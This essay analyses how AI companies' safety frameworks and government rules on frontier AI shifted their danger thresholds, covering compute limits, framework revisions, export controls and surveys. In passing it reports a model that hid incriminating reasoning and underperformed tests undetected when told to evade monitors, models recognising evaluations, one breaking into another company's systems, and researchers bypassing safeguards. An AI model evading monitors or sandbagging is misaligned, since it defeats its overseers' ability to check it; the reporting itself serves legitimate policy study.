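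OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading the reasoning they write before they answer. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra had more control over this reasoning than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When told to perform badly on a test on purpose, Astra could do so undetected. This is a problem for any framework built on thresholds, because a company can't rule out an ability that the model can hide. OpenAI had seen this only when it instructed the model to evade its monitors, and it found Astra better behaved overall.

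The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework called for a halt in development until the company had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI stopped some training but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. Whether the framework required a complete halt depends on when OpenAI settled on those safeguards, and the published version sets out detailed security controls only for the High level. OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but it doesn't appear to have published that update by early December 2026. The closest document is one from 18 November that, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes OpenAI's safeguards at each stage from training to public release.

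As with GPT-2 in 2019, OpenAI released a model it had at first held back, without ever saying how much risk it would accept. This time, safeguards probably explain much of the decision to release, since the company devoted weeks and a good deal of computing to them while its estimate of the model's ability went up. Its tolerance for risk may also have risen, but nothing it has published would show this.

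### Google DeepMind's earlier warnings

Google DeepMind has moved towards caution. It published its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024 and added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. Version 3.1, from April 2026, raised a security standard and introduced warning levels that a model reaches before the main thresholds.

An earlier warning gives the company more time without lowering the main threshold. If the threshold is a score of 80 and models gain 10 points every three months, a warning at 60 gives the company six months to prepare. Anthropic's laboratory trial shows why that time matters, because newer models came out before it finished.

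Raising a security standard is closer to a change in the danger line. A company that now requires more protection for the same ability would refuse to go ahead with protection it previously accepted. It must either see more risk in that ability or tolerate less risk. Competition therefore hasn't pushed every framework in the same direction, though both of these changes burden a company far less than a pause would.

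### What a framework reveals about belief

A company might weaken a threshold because it has become less worried, because its rivals are catching up or because it has found the old wording impossible to apply. It might strengthen one because it is more worried or because a law requires it. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the requirements of California and the European Union. It covers harmful manipulation, which is closely related to the risk that OpenAI had dropped from its own Preparedness Framework a year earlier. In its announcement (OpenAI, 2026), the company describes the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach, with practices that go beyond legal requirements. The new document therefore does not show that the company changed its mind twice.

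Some companies, including Anthropic, keep their legal compliance framework separate from their own safety policy. This helps researchers because a change in the policy is then better evidence of what the company believes.

Omissions are harder to interpret. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy no longer mentions nuclear and radiological weapons or cyber operations, and does not explain why. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may now think these risks are unlikely to end in catastrophe. Anthropic may equally have decided to concentrate on fewer risks. Six months after version 3.0, OpenAI put a model in its highest category for cyber ability alone.

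Explicit statements of changed belief, like Anthropic's about autonomous replication, are more informative than the wording of a threshold. So is what a company gives up. OpenAI paused for two weeks and uses extra computing power for monitoring, which it would have little reason to do if it thought the danger was imaginary. However, some of this would also make sense if it mainly feared another embarrassing break-in.

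Frameworks also record only what the company's leaders decided. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. Those models were far stronger than the public ones and had been hard to control in tests. Some employees thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted training to stop. There was also debate about keeping future models for internal use. Anthropic responded that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said new safety requirements could delay its releases.

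If the report is representative, many employees have come to place these models above their line for release, and some place them above their line for training too. Anthropic's response suggests that the two lines may be close together for loss of control, since a model inside the company can reach its code and staff. But a news report can't show how many employees changed their minds or by how much. Surveys are little help, because people at the leading laboratories, who have seen the strongest models, were underrepresented even in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel.

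### OpenAI's evolving limits and Kaplan's reply

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes the plan. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would rise as confidence in safety improved and human abilities grew. OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone falls behind its rivals, and that shared rules would let each company know what the others had to do. It wants the first check to concern how well people can monitor a model, which had declined in Astra. It has not said what the first limit should be or how a company would pass the check.

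This is a plan for raising the danger line on purpose. The shifts would be warranted if confidence had to come from tests that a dangerous model would probably fail. If confidence could grow simply because nothing had gone wrong, the rules would allow the mistake of relying on a clean record. Tying limits to human ability also brings back the problem of the baseline year. If "human" means a person working with the latest AI, each new model raises the limit for the next.

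The companies would also need a common scale. OpenAI suggested using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* pieces of text that actually come next, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model that gives every correct piece of text a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options. A probability of 1/4 gives a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity is better, and developers can calculate it with little compute for any model on the same text.

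Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. A company could stop improving its model's text prediction at the agreed limit but keep training it to find software flaws. The model would get better at hacking while its perplexity stayed the same, so an unchanged limit would allow more dangerous systems every year.

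## Danger lines in government documents and decisions

Jared Kaplan objected to a fixed perplexity limit because models would grow more dangerous while staying within it. The same objection applies to some existing laws. The United States and the European Union have both used training compute as a proxy for danger, but the same amount of compute produces a more capable model every year. Numerical thresholds are the most visible official danger lines, but officials also reveal something about where they draw the line in the wording of strategies and joint statements, and when they restrict a particular system.

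### Two computing thresholds

President Biden's October 2023 Executive Order 14110 required developers to tell the US government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including how they protected it and how it performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The order didn't stop anyone from training or releasing a model. President Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025, according to Mondaq, a legal publisher. California used the same 10²⁶ threshold in its law on frontier AI later that year.

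The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations of training compute. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), the law as of September 2026 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than this amount presents systemic risk. Its developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is safe, and the European Commission can classify a model below the threshold as presenting systemic risk.

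Both thresholds mark where extra scrutiny begins, and the level of capability that officials would consider intolerable may be much higher. The tenfold difference therefore doesn't show that European officials were more afraid. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4 was above the European threshold and below the American one. Grok-3 would have exceeded both, but xAI released it in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked Biden's order.

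### How a fixed number hides a rising line

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the computing needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, making training about 2.8 times as efficient each year. If this rate is rounded to three, a threshold of *C* operations is equivalent after *n* years to *C* × 3ⁿ operations using the original methods.

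| Years since the rule was written | Threshold in the text | Equivalent with the original methods | Computing now needed to match a model that was originally at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 10²⁵ | 9 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 10²⁵ | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 3.7 × 10²³ |

After three years, the rule starts to apply at a level of capability that once took 27 times as much computing, even though its wording is unchanged. A developer could then use a twenty-seventh of the computing to match a model that was originally at the threshold, and the presumption would not apply.

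The factor of 27 is only a rough guide. Ho and colleagues' margin of error runs from a halving every five months to one every 14, which over three years gives a factor from 6 to about 150. Their estimate is also based on how well models predict text, and dangerous abilities may improve at a different rate.

Drift also comes from improvements made after a model's initial training. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that developers increasingly make such improvements, partly by letting models use more computing to work out each answer. A threshold that counts only the computing used in training leaves this out.

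The capability at which the EU's rule begins to apply keeps rising. But the rule also covers more models each year, because companies spend more on training and more models pass 10²⁵ FLOP. Someone who looked only at the number of models covered would think the rule was getting stricter.

This shift could be harmless, since people may have learned to live with models that seemed alarming in 2024, but the line can rise without any official arguing that. Keeping the line at its original capability would require cutting the threshold to 3.7 × 10²³ after three years, which would bring many smaller developers under the rules. The AI Act lets the Commission change the number and mentions better algorithms as a possible reason. If the Commission leaves it alone, outsiders may not know whether officials decided to accept the higher line or didn't revisit it. Toh and Jain recommend using computing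 only as a first filter and giving more weight to tests of dangerous abilities.

### From Bletchley to Paris

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration with the EU at the first international summit on AI safety. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The Paris summit statement of February 2025 praised the earlier meeting but contained no such warning. Its roughly 60 signatories emphasised competition, jobs, the environment and wider access to AI.

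France had chosen a broader agenda and the signatories were different, so the statement is not clear evidence that governments had become less worried. The United States and Britain declined to sign. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, while the British government complained that the statement did too little to address national security. A government could therefore decline to sign because it wanted either less attention to danger or more.

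Three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. This narrowed the range of harms the institute covered, but the government may not have moved its danger line for severe harms. The institute kept testing the most advanced systems, and in 2026 it helped test the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 before the model's release.

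The *International AI Safety Report* changed its coverage in a similar way. Bengio and colleagues write it with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, and make no policy recommendations. The first edition, in January 2025, covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects as well as frontier dangers. The second, in February 2026, dropped those subjects to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems. Such a change can increase the share of a report about frontier dangers without anyone becoming more worried. For example, if frontier dangers filled 40 of 100 pages in the first edition and the second cut 40 of the other pages, their share would rise from 40% to 67%.

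In the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues report more evidence than in the first that criminals and state-linked groups are using AI in real cyberattacks. They also find that tests before release have become less reliable, because models more often recognise that they are being tested. An update published between the two editions (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened safeguards on new models when they could not rule out that the models could help someone make a biological weapon. Evidence like this gives officials reason to see more risk in the newest systems, but the report does not address how much risk they should accept.

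### China's frameworks

A Chinese standards committee published version 1.0 of its *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2024 and version 2.0 a year later. Version 1.0 already mentioned that AI could one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to take control from people. Version 2.0 made preventing a loss of control one of its governing principles. The two versions are easier to compare than Bletchley and Paris because the same committee wrote both under the same government. However, the change mostly gave an existing fear more prominence, and neither version sets a capability at which development must stop.

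In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten humanity's survival. This goes further than the framework's warning because it describes part of the danger as already visible. But an essay in a party journal has a different purpose from a technical standard, and this one appeared while China was calling for international cooperation on AI safety. If Chinese regulators also began to hold back the country's own models, that would be stronger evidence of a lower danger line.

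### The United States changes direction

Trump's revocation of Biden's order in January 2025 reflected a change of government more than a change in officials' views. Later decisions are more informative because the same administration moved in one direction and then reversed.

A January 2026 strategy for the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, stated that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) quotes this sentence as an example of the administration's emphasis on speed. It is an unusually direct statement that falling behind would be worse than the risk that AI might not reliably do what people intend.

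The administration took a more cautious step on 2 June, when Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that required officials to design a voluntary review for the most capable models. Developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order explicitly ruled out using this process to create a compulsory licence. Mondaq attributes the shift towards caution to models that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

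The final terms reflect concerns about competition as well as danger. Trump withdrew an earlier version because of fears it would hold back American companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models* reports that officials then cut the review period from 90 days to 30, which helped persuade him to sign. Their estimate of the danger may not have changed.

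The order's capability threshold is secret. The order applies to a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of cyber ability. The White House finished the framework in August without publishing it, and Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that it excludes models that anyone can download. Five Democratic senators asked how officials would decide which models were a national security risk. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

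The agency has good reasons to hide the details of a test of how well a model can attack computers, but hiding them would also let the agency change the threshold without anyone outside finding out. Even a published count of covered models wouldn't reveal the change, because the count could grow as models improve even if the threshold rose.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his government restricted two models that Anthropic had released on 9 June, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both were the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to selected partners for defending computer systems.

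On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check customers' nationalities quickly enough, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the national security concern. The government published neither the order nor its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies a 2018 export control law as the most likely authority and calls the order's breadth unprecedented.

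In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic later described what had alarmed officials. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including one from OpenAI, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit code.

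If Anthropic's tests are right, the ability in Amazon's report can't have been the government's danger line, because officials took no action against the weaker models. They may have feared that a bypass that exposed ordinary abilities would lead to one that exposed Mythos 5's much stronger ones. Or they may have lost confidence in the company. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Just Security also mentions speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Department of War had labelled a supply chain risk in February.

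The government's treatment of OpenAI is a partial test of whether officials were worried about capability. If they were, they should also have been cautious about a comparable model from another company. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request that month, which suggests that capability mattered. But OpenAI received a request before fully releasing its model, while Anthropic received an order after releasing its own, so capability may not have been the only factor.

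The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It had also agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on rules for future models and report malicious activity. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he based the decision on an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. Diversion means a product reaching someone who shouldn't have it.

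The models had the same underlying abilities on 30 June as on 12 June, so the government accepted what it had refused 18 days earlier. Better safeguards or political pressure to restore a popular product could explain this without any change in tolerance. On the day the controls ended, the director of the CIA compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons, so lifting the controls does not show that the whole government had stopped worrying.

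The suspension applied only to foreign nationals, but Americans also lost access because Anthropic could not separate the two groups. Officials were therefore limiting who could use the system, which is different from judging it too dangerous to exist.

### The talks between Trump and Xi

When Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026, he called for AI to remain under human control and Trump resisted limits on it, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They still agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety. The White House said they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A measure of concern that counts references to superintelligence in US documents will therefore probably jump after September 2026, whether or not officials'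 beliefs have changed.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Their public positions had changed little, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) summarises them in its title. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

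Two years earlier, Biden and Xi had agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new commitment covers far more decisions but is much vaguer. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work. An officer is involved in the decision whether they study every target or approve a list of 500 in a minute. The commitment's wider scope therefore may not mean that both governments have become more cautious.

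The agreement limits how armies may use AI but not how capable AI may become. A government could keep to it while building a system that its rival considers intolerable. The agreement therefore does little to settle where each country's danger line lies, which both would need to know for deterrence to work.

### How much official words and actions reveal

Rival governments have reasons to exaggerate or hide their fears. A country that is behind in AI may call for limits because they would slow the leader, and the leader may play down the danger to avoid those limits.

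Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a government is privately alarmed about AI or untroubled by it. An alarmed government would call for international limits with a probability of 80%, and an untroubled one that is behind its rival would do so with a probability of 60%. When the observer hears such a call, she should raise her estimate that the government is alarmed only to

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 57%

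Suppose instead that the government holds back one of its own country's best models. If an alarmed government has an 80% chance of doing this and an untroubled one has a 10% chance, her estimate should rise to 89%. Actions with serious drawbacks are better evidence because a government has less reason to take them if it isn't worried.

By this reasoning, the June suspension is stronger evidence than either leader's public remarks. But the observer also has to allow for the government's quarrel with Anthropic, whose contract talks with the Pentagon had collapsed earlier in 2026 over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. If that quarrel raised the chance that an untroubled government would act from 10% to 40%, her estimate that the government was troubled would be only 67%. OpenAI's restricted release should raise that estimate somewhat, since the quarrel with Anthropic can't explain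 the restriction.

A change of government can shift policy without anyone changing their mind, just as survey results can shift when each round questions new people. The officials who wrote Biden's order and those who revoked it may have disagreed all along. Trump's administration between January 2025 and June 2026 is closer to a panel survey, which questions the same people each time, although individual officials come and go. Its turn towards caution is the best evidence in these documents that people in government changed their minds, and the timing fits Mondaq's explanation that new cyber abilities caused it. The administration may have become more cautious only about cyberattacks, because the June order's threshold doesn't measure biological knowledge or the ability to escape human control.

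### Asking security professionals in confidence

Officials have less reason to bargain when they answer anonymously. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, surveyed national security professionals between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues invited 350 people, found through professional networks and participants' suggestions, and 111 completed the survey. Of these, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, and their median government service was ten years. Sixteen answered in an interview and the rest online.

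The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, supported the survey. The sample is not representative of security officials, and 93% of participants had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that it may include too many people especially interested in AI's risks. All participants were based in the United States, so the results can't show how Chinese officials see these dangers.

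The median participant put the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years at 33%. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, so there was little agreement. Only 26% of participants saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Many must therefore expect some loss of control that falls well short of catastrophe.

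IST then asked participants for the highest risk of catastrophe they thought society should tolerate for the sake of leading in AI, a question the surveys of AI researchers and forecasters had left out. About 35% chose a risk of less than 1%, while 12% would accept a risk of 20% or more. Another 24% were too uncertain to give a number.

The published headline is that 61% judged the risk to be at or above the level they considered acceptable. That figure comes from the 56 people who gave usable answers to both questions:

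| Estimated risk of catastrophe by 2050 | Share of the 56 | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| In a higher range than the acceptable risk | 45% | 25 |
| In the same range | 16% | 9 |
| In a lower range | 39% | 22 |

The foreword calls this a majority of respondents, but 34 people are 31% of the 111 who took part. The nine people in the middle row are also hard to classify, because the survey offered ranges instead of exact numbers. Someone who chose "1% to under 5%" for both questions could think the risk is 4% and accept only 2%, or the reverse. Elsewhere Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that most participants think *current* risk exceeds their limit, but the question covered the whole period to 2050.

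Even with these problems, the survey comes closer to measuring officials' danger lines than any public document does, because it collected perceived risk and risk tolerance from the same people. But none of its questions covered a particular system, so the results don't show which capability would raise the risk above what a participant would tolerate. A participant might be comfortable with every model available in 2026 and expect most of the danger to come from systems built in the 2040s.

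Participants agreed much more about how governments should use AI. Almost all (96%) said that a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Smaller majorities supported bans on autonomous military action (70%), autonomous cyber operations (67%) and lethal weapons that act without human authorisation (56%). The agreement that Bessent described is therefore close to a view that many American security professionals already held, and could have come about without anyone becoming more afraid of AI.

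The survey is an awkward baseline because some people answered before the June order and the suspension of Anthropic's models, and others answered afterwards. It also closed six days before OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Comparing early and late answers might show whether the June events changed opinions, but with so few people, only a very large change would be detectable.

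If IST ran a second wave with 56 new people answering both questions, the 61% would have to rise or fall by about 26 percentage points for the survey to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Surveying the same people again would be a better test.

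## Coding document revisions as data

Most company frameworks and many government rules exist in more than one version. A researcher can measure change between versions by splitting each document into small pieces, matching each piece with its successor and following written rules, called a codebook, to record what happened to it. Applying these rules is called coding. Unlike surveys, coding is not affected by nonresponse or dropouts, but its results depend heavily on the coder's judgement.

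### Finding the old versions

Companies don't always keep superseded frameworks online. AGORA, a public archive of AI laws and policies, stores many of them, including Google DeepMind's first framework (2024), which it labels defunct. Its copies are unofficial and may omit footnotes and tables.

A developer's list of changes can omit a real change made in a footnote. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) points to a footnote in OpenAI's 2025 framework under which a model derived from one below the High threshold will ordinarily need no extra safety measures. OpenAI's 12-item list of changes doesn't mention this footnote.

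Companies also replace files without changing the version number. Zhu found nine such replacements. In one, from March 2025, Meta deleted "match or" from its statement of which models the framework covered, so the framework no longer covered models that only equalled the best existing ones. To guard against this, Zhu stored each file with a hash, a value computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone edits them.

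### What companies changed and what they disclosed

Zhu collected 43 framework files from 12 companies. Seven of the companies had published at least two labelled versions, and Zhu traced 710 commitments through 12 pairs of consecutive versions. A commitment is any statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, however weakly, from "must" down to "may".

Each commitment belongs to one of nine categories. Six cover evidence of danger: what the company tests, what triggers a threshold, how it tests, whether outsiders take part, what it publishes and what a result obliges it to do. The other three are governance, security and safeguards. Zhu recorded whether the next version kept, strengthened, weakened or removed each commitment, or moved it to another document. Zhu also recorded new commitments. A change was material if it altered the commitment's scope, trigger, actor, force, disclosure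 or consequence. Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another.

Zhu then checked each material change against the company's published explanation of the revision. Zhu coded a change as "announced" if someone reading only the explanation would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction, "partially announced" if the explanation mentioned only the general subject, and "silent" if it did not mention even that.

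| Finding | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Material changes to existing commitments that weakened, removed or relocated them | 230 of 306 | 75% |
| Material changes that were silent | 118 of 392 | 30% |
| Material changes that were only partially announced | 134 of 392 | 34% |
| Weakenings that were silent or partially announced | 130 of 187 | 70% |
| Strengthenings that were silent or partially announced | 28 of 54 | 52% |

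The last four rows leave out xAI, which published no explanations.

The 75% share of weakenings depends on the counting rules. It excludes 173 new commitments, and would fall to 48% if they all counted as strengthenings. Counting them all that way would be too generous, since some replace old commitments or promise little. The 75% is also not the share of thresholds that companies raised, because only 69 of the 480 material changes concerned triggers and thresholds.

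The difference between weakenings and strengthenings nearly disappears if only silent changes count, since companies did not mention 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings. When they did mention changes, they tended to describe weakenings more vaguely, but Zhu draws no conclusion about their motives.

Anthropic's explanation of the move from version 2.2 to 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words, yet 58 of the 86 material changes were silent or only partially announced. Anthropic published a redline, a copy with every edit marked, for each of five other revisions. Zhu traced one of these revisions in full and found that the redline showed all five material changes, while Anthropic's written summaries fully announced only three. Zhu proposes a legal requirement that companies list each material change and its direction. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires only a justification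 for the revision.

One of Anthropic's Claude models helped with the first round of coding. Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 rows one by one and spot-checked 45 of the rest. The same model then coded everything three more times without seeing the earlier codes. Zhu re-examined the 249 rows where any run disagreed, had new copies of the model code those rows blind, and revised the codes again. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50.

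These checks lowered the share of changes that were silent or partially announced only from 67% to 64%, but they lowered the share that were silent from 53% to 30%. The first of these two main figures is therefore much more reliable than the second. Zhu was the only human coder, and also wrote the codebook and settled the disputes. All the models came from the same company, and its documents were among those they coded.

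### Putting thresholds on one scale

Zhu's method compares a company with its own past. To compare companies with each other, a coder has to convert their thresholds to a common unit. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose a way to do this and to derive a minimum threshold that every company could accept. Their clearest case is AI that speeds up AI research.

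OpenAI sets the danger line at five times the 2024 rate of progress for "several months", and Anthropic sets it at double the normal rate. Google DeepMind describes progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" but gives no figure.

Next they convert the first two into extra progress, reading "several months" as three. Three months at five times the normal rate produce 15 months' worth of progress, 12 more than usual. A year at double the rate produces 24 months' worth, also 12 more than usual. OpenAI's version requires the same gain in less time, so it takes more advanced AI to reach. A company that accepts Anthropic's version should therefore accept OpenAI's too. Google DeepMind's wording is vague enough to fit. The shared minimum is then progress at five times the trend for at least three months.

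To measure progress, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. They fix the normal rate using an earlier period so the baseline can't drift. Then they compare a company's newest model with one at least three months older.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 145 in November 2025, 134 days earlier. A previous 16-point gain, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had taken 357 days. Progress was therefore about 2.7 times as fast as before (357/134), well short of the fivefold threshold. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to cross it.

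The two companies' thresholds match only at those durations. A company that progressed at three times the normal rate for a year would gain 24 extra months of progress, twice what Anthropic's wording required, without crossing the shared threshold. The index also can't show whether AI caused the acceleration or the company bought more chips. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that faster progress may warrant more precautions whatever its cause.

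A common unit can also correct a misleading comparison between versions. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework gave the example of a model that tripled the pace of algorithmic progress. Version 2.0 (Google DeepMind, 2025) gave the example of doubling the pace of overall AI progress relative to 2020–2024. These thresholds are equal under Anthropic's example of a normal year, in which effective compute grows ninefold, with better algorithms and more hardware each contributing a factor of 3. If algorithms improved three times as fast, the total would be 3³ × 3 = 81, or two normal years' progress in one. A coder who compared only the 3 and the 2 would wrongly record a stricter threshold. Version 3.0 removed both the multiplier and the baseline years, so its threshold can't be converted.

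For cyberattacks and biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues use expected harm, which is the number of attempts times the chance that each succeeds times the damage done by a success. They propose a minimum threshold for cyberattacks, although many of their inputs are their own rough estimates. They found too little evidence to set one for biological weapons.

### What scores for whole frameworks can show

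Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

Repeating the exercise would show whether companies' commitments were becoming more complete and specific, but could easily miss a change in where they draw the line. The criteria reward a company for defining a threshold, however high it is. If a company raised its threshold from AI research going twice as fast to ten times as fast, its score could stay the same. Google DeepMind lost points for deleting its "2x", even though nobody can tell whether the threshold went up or down. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* has a similar limitation. It lists conditions for halting development in eight companies'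 policies, and that number would still be eight if one company made its conditions harder to meet.

The study's before-and-after comparisons are more useful for detecting shifts. xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks during the research. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI's draft contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version of August 2025 left out. Grok 4, released the month before, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. The timing is suspicious, but xAI gave no explanation and may have dropped the thresholds for another reason.

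### A codebook for thresholds

A codebook designed to detect shifts in danger lines can be much smaller than Zhu's. It needs five fields, each with a direction.

| Field | Looser if the new version… | Tighter if the new version… |
|---|---|---|
| Ability named | drops an ability or covers fewer cases | adds an ability or covers more cases |
| Level | takes a more capable model to trigger | takes a less capable model to trigger |
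| Baseline year | compares the model with better tools or faster progress, usually from a later year | compares it with worse tools or slower progress |
| Proof required | lets the company go ahead on weaker evidence | requires stronger evidence |
| Consequence | triggers fewer or weaker precautions | triggers more or stronger precautions |

A coder can also enter "same", "unclear" or "none", the last for a field with nothing to compare. The first three fields determine which models cross the threshold, and the other two determine what the company must do about it. Applied to four real revisions, the codebook might give these results:

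| Revision | Ability | Level | Baseline | Proof | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic makes replication a checkpoint (2024) | Same | Unclear | None | Unclear | Looser |
| OpenAI stops tracking persuasion (2025) | Looser | None | None | None | None |
| Google DeepMind adds earlier warning levels (2026) | Same | Tighter | Same | Same | Same |
| Meta changes "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations" (2026) | Same | Same | Same | Tighter | Looser |

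A second careful coder could dispute every row.

For the checkpoint, Anthropic tests whether a model can do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours, and mentions replication as one ability this might foreshadow. One coder will say that the policy still covers replication, and another that software engineering has replaced it. They may also disagree about whether the consequence of reaching the checkpoint is weaker than before. The post *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* calls the loss of the automatic ASL-3 trigger a downgrade. But Anthropic aimed to have ASL-3 security in place, or nearly so, by the time a model reached the checkpoint, so a coder who looked only at security might see little change.

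In 2023 OpenAI rated a model's persuasion risk as High if it could influence people as effectively as a "country-wide change agent", and wouldn't release it until safeguards brought the rating down to Medium, the level of a typical newspaper opinion piece. After the 2025 revision removed the persuasion category, no degree of persuasiveness would block a release under the framework. A second coder might record this change as a relocation instead of a removal, since OpenAI covered harmful manipulation in a separate document in 2026. Zhu did not consult that document when coding the 2025 revision because it appeared 13 months later. Without a rule excluding later documents, a company could change the coding of an old revision by publishing a new document.

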